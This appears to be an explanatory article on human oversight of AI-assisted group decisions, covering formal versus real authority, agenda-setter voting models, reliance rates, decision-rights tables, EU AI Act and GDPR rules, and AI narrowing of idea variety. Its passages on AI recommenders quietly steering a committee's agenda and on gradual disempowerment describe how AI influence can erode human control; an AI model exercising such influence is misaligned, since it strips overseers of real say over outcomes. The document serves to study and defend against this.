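# Human oversight of AI-assisted group decisions

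## What it means for a group to keep the final say

Human oversight of AI-assisted group decisions concerns committees, boards, panels and project teams that decide with the help of an AI system. The system may propose options, rank them, summarise the evidence or manage the discussion, while people usually keep the last vote. Research on this oversight examines whether that vote still determines the result and how a group can make sure it does. It draws on the economics of organisations, voting theory, social psychology and experiments on how people use machine advice.

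A group has the *final say* when it has the formal right to approve, reject or change a decision. Suppose a hospital needs a ward manager and 240 people apply. Software screens the applications, selects eight, produces a half-page summary of each and ranks them. A panel of three reads the eight summaries, interviews the top four candidates and votes. The panel has the final say because it can reject any or all of the eight, and nobody can make the appointment without its vote.

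Yet software eliminated 232 of the 240 applicants before any person had looked at them. The *option set*, meaning the alternatives the group compares, was the eight people the software picked, and the panel knew them only through the software's summaries until the interviews. The software had no vote, but it may have had a great deal of *effective influence*, which is how far an actor changes the outcome, whether or not it holds the final say. Its influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the panel would have appointed the same woman after reading all 240 files, the software saved it a week but did not change the outcome.

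### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a similar distinction within firms between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over the board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. Formal and real authority differ because a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and their goals are roughly compatible.

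Their model is short enough to work through. A principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the agent with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she is not, she takes the agent's suggestion, provided he has one, and on average it brings her αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his favourite serves her. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she can expect

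E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

and the agent has real authority in a share (1 − E)·e of cases. Now put the hiring panel in the principal's place and the software in the agent's, with invented figures: E = 0.2, e = 0.9, α = 0.7. The panel decides on its own knowledge in 20% of cases and endorses the software's choice in 72%. In the last 8% neither side knows enough and the post stays empty. The panel's expected result is 0.704B. If it refused every suggestion it could not check for itself, it would get 0.2B.

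On these terms, it is sensible to sign off without reading the files, so telling a panel to be more critical achieves little if it still has one afternoon for them. A higher E would change the split, but that takes time. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give real authority to the subordinate. They also mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept the document if they get involved only once it arrives.

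Part of the model does not apply to software. The model's agent has a career and tastes of his own and works harder when nobody is likely to overrule him, a motive that software lacks. But α can still describe how well the software's ranking criterion fits what the panel wants from a ward manager, though the panel may have no idea how large α is.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply the same distinction to research teams that include AI systems. They argue that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives the others see can shape a decision even without the right to approve it. They count human approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or pass it upwards. (An *override* is a group decision that departs from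 the system's recommendation.) Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality. The framework is conceptual, with no measurements, but its conditions provide a usable test. A panel that sees eight summaries and no files fails the first condition because it cannot inspect the relevant evidence.

### What a proposer can win without a vote

A group that has all the information it needs can still lose most of its power if someone else writes the proposals. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local spending votes in which an official body, called the agenda setter, proposes a single budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback applies that the setter does not control, such as last year's budget.

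A committee of three is voting on a budget. Its members would ideally spend 40, 50 and 70, and the status quo is 20. An official who would like 90 writes the only proposal. Each member votes for whichever figure is closer to her ideal, and votes yes if the two are equally close. The median member's ideal of 50 is 30 above the status quo, so she will accept anything up to 80. The official proposes 80. The members at 50 and 70 vote yes, the member at 40 votes no, and the budget passes. At 81 the median member would have voted no and the budget would have stayed at 20. With preferences of this kind, the highest budget that can pass is twice the median ideal minus the status quo, which here is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80.

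The median member ended up exactly as far from her ideal as she started. All three members preferred 70 to 80, but nobody put 70 to the vote. If members had been free to make their own proposals, 50 would have beaten every other figure. The committee held the final say throughout, but this only protected it against outcomes that a majority liked less than the status quo.

That protection shrinks as the status quo gets worse. If the fallback is 40, the official can get at most 60. If it is zero, he could get up to 100, so he takes the 90 he wants. Romer and Rosenthal expected to see this in Oregon, where school districts had to ask voters for any budget above a statutory amount tied to their 1916 figures. They predicted that, other things equal, districts with a lower statutory amount would spend more. For a hiring panel, the fallback is an empty post, so a ward that has gone six months without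 a manager will accept a weaker shortlist than one with a capable deputy in charge.

The model assumes that the setter knows what every voter wants, faces no rival and calls only one vote. It also matters which voter is decisive, and this is not always the median member. In a three-voter example about replacing a bridge, Romer and Rosenthal found that the decisive voter changed with the quality of the old bridge. Rosenthal (2012) conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Software is also in one respect a less skilled setter than the official. A system that simply proposed its own top value, 90, would lose the vote, because 90 is further from 50 than 20 is. To exploit a committee, a setter has to know what the committee will tolerate. A system tuned on which suggestions people accept could acquire something like that knowledge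 without anyone intending it.

One might hope that a second and third round of proposals would restore the balance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show that they can do the opposite. In their version the setter makes a fresh proposal after each vote, and whatever wins becomes the new default. Their small example has four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z. The group starts at z, and three voters rank the policies as follows:

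| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

The setter proposes y, then x, then w. Each passes, since two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x. The group started at z and ends at w, although every voter prefers z to w. The result is the same if the voters look ahead. In the first round, they can work out that rejecting y will eventually lead to x and accepting it will lead to w. Two of the three prefer w to x, so they accept y.

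Ali and colleagues conclude that such a setter is "effectively a dictator" if there are enough rounds, the process has a fixed end, and every outcome except her favourite has some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. A budget that is a single number does not meet the last condition. In the standard spatial model, choices with three or more dimensions almost always do, and a project plan that trades cost against scope and timing looks more like those. The result is a theorem about legislatures, but an assistant that redrafts the plan after each objection, while nobody else drafts anything, has the same role as the setter.

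### Four ways AI enters a group

An AI system can do more than shortlist options. It can be a recommender, a facilitator, a participant or one member's private assistant, and the same product can fill more than one of these roles in a meeting.

A recommender offers a *recommendation*, which is an option, ranking or prediction that people may reject. The hospital's software is one example. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*; 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. Commercial surveys report much higher figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers for the company Resume Genius, in which 79% said their firm used AI somewhere in hiring and 35% said it screened or ranked applications. Some of the gap comes from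 the wording, since "somewhere in hiring" includes scheduling interviews and writing job ads, and SHRM's figure is the safer one to use. In another survey, reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects some applicants before a person reviews them. The software makes the decision for those applicants, so it is no longer acting as a recommender.

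A *facilitator* is a person or AI system that manages a discussion by summarising, prompting or questioning, but has no vote. *Keep meetings focused and productive with Facilitator in Teams* (Rustemeyer, 2025) announced such an agent for Microsoft's meeting software in October 2025. According to Microsoft, the agent looks for an agenda, prompts people to set goals if it finds none, runs a timer, and writes up key decisions and open questions during the meeting. Participants can edit these notes. Such a system can influence a group, particularly members who missed the meeting, through what its notes record as settled. It is hard to tell how widely AI facilitators are used. In a Voronoi chart of Gallup data on the AI tools that US workers use, 12% of respondents used meeting assistants or transcription tools, but this category includes tools that only transcribe.

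As a participant, the system argues its own view and may vote. This role is the rarest and gets the most publicity. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm, Deep Knowledge, announced an AI member of its board, though later reports described it as an observer because Hong Kong does not allow non-human directors. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) retells that story and tests the idea with ten groups. In each group, two English teachers and an AI ranked three student essays with equal votes. The teachers valued the AI's opinion but gave it a secondary place because it could not follow the discussion or build on it. A hidden operator ran the system and could make it ask and answer only by preset rules, so we can infer little from its stiffness about how a current language model would perform in the same role. Research on the role remains thin. *What Types of Human-AI Teams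 Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams, most of which paired one person with one AI system. The AI advised others in 32 experiments and managed them in two.

The private assistant is probably the most common of the four and the hardest to see. One member asks a chatbot about the candidates the evening before and arrives with an opinion, and the others do not know where it came from. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports Gallup's finding that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, with 30% using it at least a few times a week and 15% daily. Among users, 49% used it for search or research and 39% for general help or problem-solving. Gallup did not ask how much of this use fed into group decisions. But with half the workforce using these tools, a panel of three in which nobody has privately consulted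 one is unlikely to be the norm.

### Failures that groups bring with them

Groups had their own ways of deciding badly before any software joined them, and four of these matter for what follows.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first number or proposal on later judgments. If the panel sees a score of 87 beside a candidate's name before the interview, a member who would have given 70 may give 80 and regard that as her own opinion.

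Zheng and colleagues' essay-ranking study defines *conformity* as people's tendency to change their decisions to follow the majority. For example, a panel member might drop her doubts about the candidate an AI ranked first because the other two members favour that candidate. If those two were only repeating the AI's ranking, she has deferred to a single opinion.

*Premature consensus* occurs when a group settles on an answer before it has compared its options or heard the objections. A ranked list makes this easy because it gives the group an answer in the first minute. A group that stops deliberating too early looks much like an efficient one to outsiders.

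The fourth failure is talking mostly about what everyone already knows. All three members have read the same summary, so they discuss that, and the member who used to work with the second candidate never mentions how the candidate handled a staffing crisis. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows.

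### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A group can also go wrong in how it treats the recommendation itself, and in two opposite directions. Cross what the system got right or wrong with what the group did about it, and there are four cases:

| | Group follows the recommendation | Group rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
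| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The *over-reliance* rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and the *under-reliance* rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject, so the two have different denominators. Suppose a system advises yes or no on 100 applications and is right on 80. The panel follows 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and its over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The panel reaches the right answer 80 times (72 plus the 8 errors it caught), exactly as often as if it had followed every recommendation without review, so its accuracy alone cannot show whether it reviewed them.

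Neither rate shows why people followed a recommendation. *Deference* means adopting a recommendation because it comes from the system, not because anyone checked its merits, and a panel can defer to a correct recommendation as well as a wrong one. The rates also don't measure influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental studies, ten of which sort decisions by the four cells above. Under that scheme, a person who would have made the same mistake without the advice still counts as over-relying on it. To tell whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what people thought beforehand, so 20 of the 22 studies had participants decide both before and after seeing the advice. The hospital panel opened the ranking first, so it has no earlier judgment to compare.

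## Deciding in advance what people must decide

The hospital panel lost control of most of the appointment before it met, because nobody had settled which parts of the decision people should make. A group can settle this before it has a candidate or budget to argue over. The familiar way to describe such arrangements is a scale, and *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a well-known one with ten levels of automation. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards. The ward-manager software is at level 3 for the eight applicants it shows the panel, and at level 7 or higher for the 232 it rejected. No single level describes the software, because its authority differs from one step to the next.

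### A table of decision rights

Zheng and colleagues' 9A framework for AI-assisted science treats authority as specific to each action. An actor may have the right to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate, and having one of these rights does not imply having any other. Job titles often don't show which rights an actor has. For example, a team can call an AI agent its "critic" without deciding whether it may halt an experiment or only flag a problem.

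Zheng and colleagues compare three research systems in these terms. In Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones to test in the laboratory. In AutoResearchClaw, the agents can move through the stages of a project alone, but a person decides at set checkpoints whether the work continues. In the Virtual Lab, a researcher sets the objective and can redirect the inquiry, while an AI "principal investigator" runs the discussions among the other agents. The phrase "human in the loop" fits all three systems, though the human has different powers in each.

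A group decision can be broken into eight steps: framing the question, setting criteria, finding options, gathering evidence, ranking, choosing, carrying out the choice and, if necessary, reopening it. Five rights matter at each step. To *propose* is to add something for the group to consider, and to *recommend* is to put one option or order forward for adoption. To *approve* is to make it the decision. To *stop* is to halt the step without putting anything in its place, and to *escalate* is to pass the matter to someone with more authority. The hospital might fill in its table like this:

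| Step | Propose | Recommend | Approve | Stop | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: what the post is for | Ward staff, panel, software | Panel | Director of nursing | Director of nursing | Director, to the hospital board |
| Criteria and their weights | Ward staff, panel, software | HR officer | Panel, before anyone opens a file | HR officer | Any panel member, to the director |
| Options: who is shortlisted | Software, any panel member | Software | Panel | Any panel member | HR officer, to the director |
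| Evidence: what the panel relies on | Software, panel, candidates | Software | The member assigned to each file | Any panel member | Any panel member, to the HR officer |
| Ranking | Panel members first, then software | Panel members, software | Panel | Any panel member | Any panel member, to the director |
| Choice | Panel members | Panel members | Panel, by majority | Director of nursing | Any panel member, to the director |
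| Execution: offer and rejection letters | Software | HR officer | Panel chair | Panel chair, HR officer, software | HR officer, to the director |
| Reopening | Applicants, panel, HR officer, software | HR officer | Director of nursing | Nobody | Applicants, to the hospital board |

The software may propose or recommend at most steps, but it cannot approve anything. The only thing it can stop is the offer letter, which it can hold back if it cannot confirm the candidate's nursing registration. This delays the offer by a day, and a person can lift the hold. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine and reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to undo. Rejection letters need stronger authorisation because they are hard to undo, since good applicants take other jobs once they receive one.

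The shortlist is harder because three people cannot read 240 files in an afternoon. "Approve" has to mean something they can do, such as approving the rule behind the shortlist and checking a sample of its results. Suppose they read 20 of the 232 rejected files, chosen at random. If the software wrongly rejected 23 people, the panel has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If it wrongly rejected two, the chance is about 17%. With a sample of this size, the panel will probably detect a bad rule but will usually miss an isolated mistake, so applicants can also ask to reopen the decision.

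The group must also decide who may change the table. If the HR officer can switch on automatic rejection in the software's settings, the panel has little control over the shortlist, even with the right to approve it. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an authorisation rule as another action that somebody must have authority over, and here it should be the director. They also concede that reviews and records take time, and that simple assistance or mostly autonomous operation may suit bounded, low-risk tasks with results that are easy to verify. A group choosing a caterer, for example, does not need a table with eight rows. Their framework has not yet been tested in real scientific work or in hospitals.

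### The case against a human final say

The hospital's table assigns every approval to a person, and there is good evidence that this can reduce accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis is close to a direct test of giving people the final say.

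They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 on tasks that required choosing among fixed options. On tasks that required creating something, the combinations had a gain of 0.19, though with so few results it could be chance.

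Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (an effect size of 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (an effect size of 0.54). They illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. If so, groups will often struggle to oversee AI, because they tend to bring in software for the things they do badly.

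The comparison uses a demanding baseline, because researchers learn which of the two was better once the results are in, whereas a committee has to guess beforehand. The loss also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, show no overall effect in either direction, which might have suggested that newer systems were closing the gap.

Later evidence does not support this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 results that also tested AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may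 be wrong. Still, the pattern matches the one they found by hand in 2024. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although such comparisons cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, work out where the division should fall for yes-or-no questions. The AI gives each case a probability x that the answer is yes, and it is calibrated, so that 70% of the cases it rates at 0.7 really are yes. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 0.9 when x is 0.1 or 0.9 and only 0.5 when x is 0.5. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who has seen x gets the case right. People should then decide the cases where

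V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

and the AI should decide the rest.

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, and could look things up. When the probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the AI alone did better than they did. A second group then tried out different policies. The last column below is a calculation for a 2026 model with web access that assumes people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

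| Policy | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% | – |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI decides the cases it is confident about; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| AI decides a somewhat wider range of cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% | – |

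With GPT-4o, giving people the final say on every case was slightly worse than using the AI alone, and splitting the cases between people and the AI was best. When cases were split, showing people the AI's probability made no detectable difference. People's main fault was overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have gained 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting people's neglect of the AI. Earlier work with professional radiologists found the opposite problem, so the right remedy may depend on who is overseeing the AI.

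With the newer model, people would decide 13.9% of the cases instead of 45.5%, and involving them would add less than half a point. Letting them decide every case would lose 3.7 points. These figures may understate the model's performance, because 12 of 20 apparent errors checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

This is a strong argument for automating questions that have a right answer and come up often enough for someone to estimate V, such as whether an applicant holds a valid nursing registration. Choosing the best ward manager from eight applicants is not such a question, because the hospital fills the post once every few years and never finds out how the other seven would have done.

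Forecasting is less clear-cut, because people and machines are now about equally good at it. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20. The bots needed careful selection, since a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. With scores this close, accuracy is no reason for a board either to keep the final say over a forecast or to give it up. However, few boards include professional forecasters, and a board that has a forecast of patient numbers still has to decide whether to build the clinic.

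### The case for keeping it

Gao and colleagues say that even the most advanced AI agents should not have final decision-making authority. They base this on a principle of human-centred design, not on performance. The more specific arguments for giving humans the final say apply more narrowly, and to different rows of the table.

Some questions have no single correct answer because they depend on what people value. The hospital's two finalists might be a first-rate clinician and a gifted manager of people, and the panel may disagree about which the ward needs. More information about the candidates will not settle that, and a score can settle it only by adopting somebody's weights. If the aim is only to discover what the panel wants, a model's prediction could be enough, since a good model might predict what the panel would conclude after a week of discussion better than the panel can in an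 afternoon. But a prediction is not enough where a decision binds other people partly because those entitled to make it did so, as with a council's budget. Contested values are therefore a reason to leave framing, criteria and the final choice to people, but they give little reason to do the same with tasks such as checking a registration number.

Accountability requires a person, because somebody has to give the unsuccessful internal candidate reasons and take the blame if the appointment goes badly, and nobody can dismiss or discipline a piece of software. Courts have found company directors at fault for approving accounts they had not properly examined. But an organisation can make someone responsible for every decision without having a person decide every case. The HR officer, for example, can answer for an automated registration check that she chose, tested and can switch off. Zheng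 and colleagues warn that a person whose approval is a formality can be blamed for outcomes she could not meaningfully control. Accountability is therefore a reason to give the person who will answer for a step the power to change it, but it does not justify collecting signatures from people who cannot check what they are signing.

People may also catch rare errors that don't show up in averages. Suppose a system gets 990 of 1,000 decisions right, and a reviewer corrects six of the ten errors but overturns 3% of the correct decisions, or about 30. Accuracy falls from 99% to 96.6%, so by the standard of the experiments above she has made things worse. Her review is still worthwhile if letting an error through does more than five times as much harm as overturning a correct decision (30 ÷ 6 = 5). That may justify reviewing for errors such as appointing someone with a concealed record of harming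 patients, but not for errors such as interviewing a mediocre candidate. Review is easier to justify if she can only stop a decision and send it back, because a mistaken stop then causes only a delay. This is why the right to stop is less restricted than the right to approve in the hospital's table.

Reviewers are likely to pay the least attention to an AI's confident errors, which are the errors they are there to catch. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 0.5 probability of being true.

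On a much larger scale, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people to work, vote and take part. As AI systems replace those contributions, institutions have less need to respond to people, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in another. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each handover can be sensible on its own, and those who refuse are at a disadvantage against their competitors.

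In the hospital, the panel might hand over the summaries this year because the software writes better ones, the ranking next year, and the criteria the year after, because the software has records of which managers stayed. Each handover would pass a test of accuracy, but eventually the panel would be voting on a list that none of its members could have drawn up, because they would have read no applications for years. This is a theory about the long run, not an experimental result, and one panel's vote will not decide how much influence people keep in society. The theory also doesn't identify which tasks people should keep. Its practical implication is that the director, when using the authority to change the table, should review all the handovers together and ask what the panel could still do without the software, because each handover will always look reasonable on its own.

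The hospital should therefore amend its table to let the software settle registration and other factual requirements when its confidence is high, and send unclear cases to the HR officer. The accuracy evidence supports this change, and neither contested values nor accountability is a reason against it. That evidence does not justify letting the software set the criteria or choose between the finalists.

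### What European law requires

The law limits how a group in the European Union can fill in its table. The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, which would include the hospital's software.

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. Oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy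 and the context. The article requires that people be able to override the system, but it does not specify how many of the 232 rejected files someone should open.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match can do great harm in these areas. Separate checks catch more false matches. If each checker misses one false match in five, two working independently will both miss one in 25, but if the second simply goes along with the first, the figure is still one in five.

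None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. It also softens organisations' duty on AI literacy, from ensuring that their staff have a sufficient level of it to taking measures to support its development.

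Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision, so the hospital's 232 automatic rejections are a more pressing legal problem than the ranking of the eight.

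Adding a token human reviewer at the end does not exempt a decision from the rule. European data protection authorities have advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court did not treat the lender's formal right to decide as conclusive, which brings the law close to the idea of effective influence. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so an organisation that relies on one of the exceptions should check the wording in force.

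### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that such rules protect anyone. He surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. His first objection is that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. His second, more serious objection is that requiring human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because the agency can point to the oversight as a safeguard, and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the official who failed to catch its mistake.

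The law already addresses some of this. Article 14 mentions over-reliance by name and requires a real power to override, though being aware of a bias does not remove it. A better defence of oversight is that it does more than improve accuracy. An applicant who can demand a human hearing and contest her rejection has gained something even if the first reviewer was careless, and abolishing the requirement would take that away while leaving the software in place. The effectiveness of oversight can also be tested, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to costly experiments.

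Green still wants algorithms to be supervised, but he would have an agency first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. His objection is hardest to answer where someone approves case after case with little time and no independent information, which is how many organisations would use the hospital's software. It is much weaker against people setting the criteria or weighing two finalists. His remedy also shows a gap in the hospital's table, which starts with framing the post even though somebody bought the software before the panel existed. The table needs a new first row stating who may approve the software's use, on what evidence, and who may withdraw it.

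## Building the options: when AI suggestions narrow the choice and when they widen it

A table of decision rights sets out who may add or discard options, but the group still needs options worth choosing between. The budget committee that wanted 50 and ended up with 80 had the final say but only one proposal. An AI system can write twenty more in seconds. Whether they widen the group's choice depends on how much they differ and when they arrive.

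### Number, variety and overlap

Suppose the hospital asks the staff of three wards for ideas to stop nurses leaving, and each team uses a chatbot. The *number* of options is how many each team has to choose from. Their *variety* is how much the options on one team's list differ from each other. *Overlap* is how similar the teams' lists are. If each ward used to produce five ideas and now produces 20, the number has quadrupled. But if 12 of the 20 are versions of flexible shifts, variety may have fallen. If all three wards hand in much the same 20, overlap is high, and the director gets few ideas beyond those on one team's list.

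A committee that makes a single choice needs many options that differ from one another. Overlap between sets of options matters mainly to someone comparing the work of several groups, but it also causes trouble within a group when members prepare separately with the same chatbot. Shortlists of people can lack variety too, since eight applicants may all have had the same career.

Researchers usually measure variety and overlap with the same tool. Software turns the text of each idea into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that ideas with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 1 if the ideas mean almost the same thing and near 0 if they are unrelated. A high average similarity over all pairs of one team's ideas means little variety, while a high average over pairs from different people or teams means a lot of overlap. Many papers call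 both measures "diversity", so findings can seem to conflict when they are about different things.

### Evidence of narrowing

The best-known result is that people's ideas overlap more when they use ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people thought of gifts, designed toys or found new uses for household items, some with ChatGPT and some without. Each person submitted one idea, so the analysis compares individuals and does not measure the variety of one group's list. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, the ideas of ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons.

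The most extreme case was a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Penn Today reports that only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working without it. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Axios' *Study* (2025) identifies the models as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now well out of date.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had already found something similar in fiction. Writers who could ask GPT-4 for one or five story ideas wrote stories that evaluators rated as more creative, but those stories resembled each other more.

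The effect is usually much smaller than in the toy task. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found that AI use made people's work slightly more alike. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a random AI-assisted piece would be more similar to the other work in its group than a random unaided piece would be to the other work in its own. If AI made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

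The effect was stronger for tasks with specific constraints, such as improving public transport, than for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Most committee business is more like the public transport task, so the average over all tasks probably understates the effect on committees.

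*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the variety of a whole list. The researchers compared 200 ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021, for products that college students might buy for $50 or less, with 200 ideas from GPT-4. Potential buyers preferred GPT-4's ideas, with an average purchase probability of 46% to 49%, depending on the prompt, against 40% for the students' ideas. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 best ideas. But its ideas were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, against 0.22 for the students'.

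A list with less variety can still be better. The student ideas least like anything GPT-4 proposed also tended to appeal less to buyers, which suggests that losing some of that variety did little harm. This reasoning works when everyone accepts one measure of success, such as sales, but less well when group members want different things, because an option with a poor average score may be the one that a member would have argued for.

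Terwiesch and colleagues then tried to restore the variety, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A score of 1 would mean the ideas had nothing in common.

| Source of the ideas | Variety (1 − average similarity) |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
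| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft ideas and then make them more diverse | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

Pooling models from four companies came closest to the students. The best of those models scored 0.756 alone, so the main benefit of pooling is that a group doesn't need to know which model is best. Pooling doesn't guarantee variety, either. Dolan also describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave answers to creativity tests that were more alike than those of 102 people. Personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, worked about as well as pooling. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the ideas shared the same few features, especially scents.

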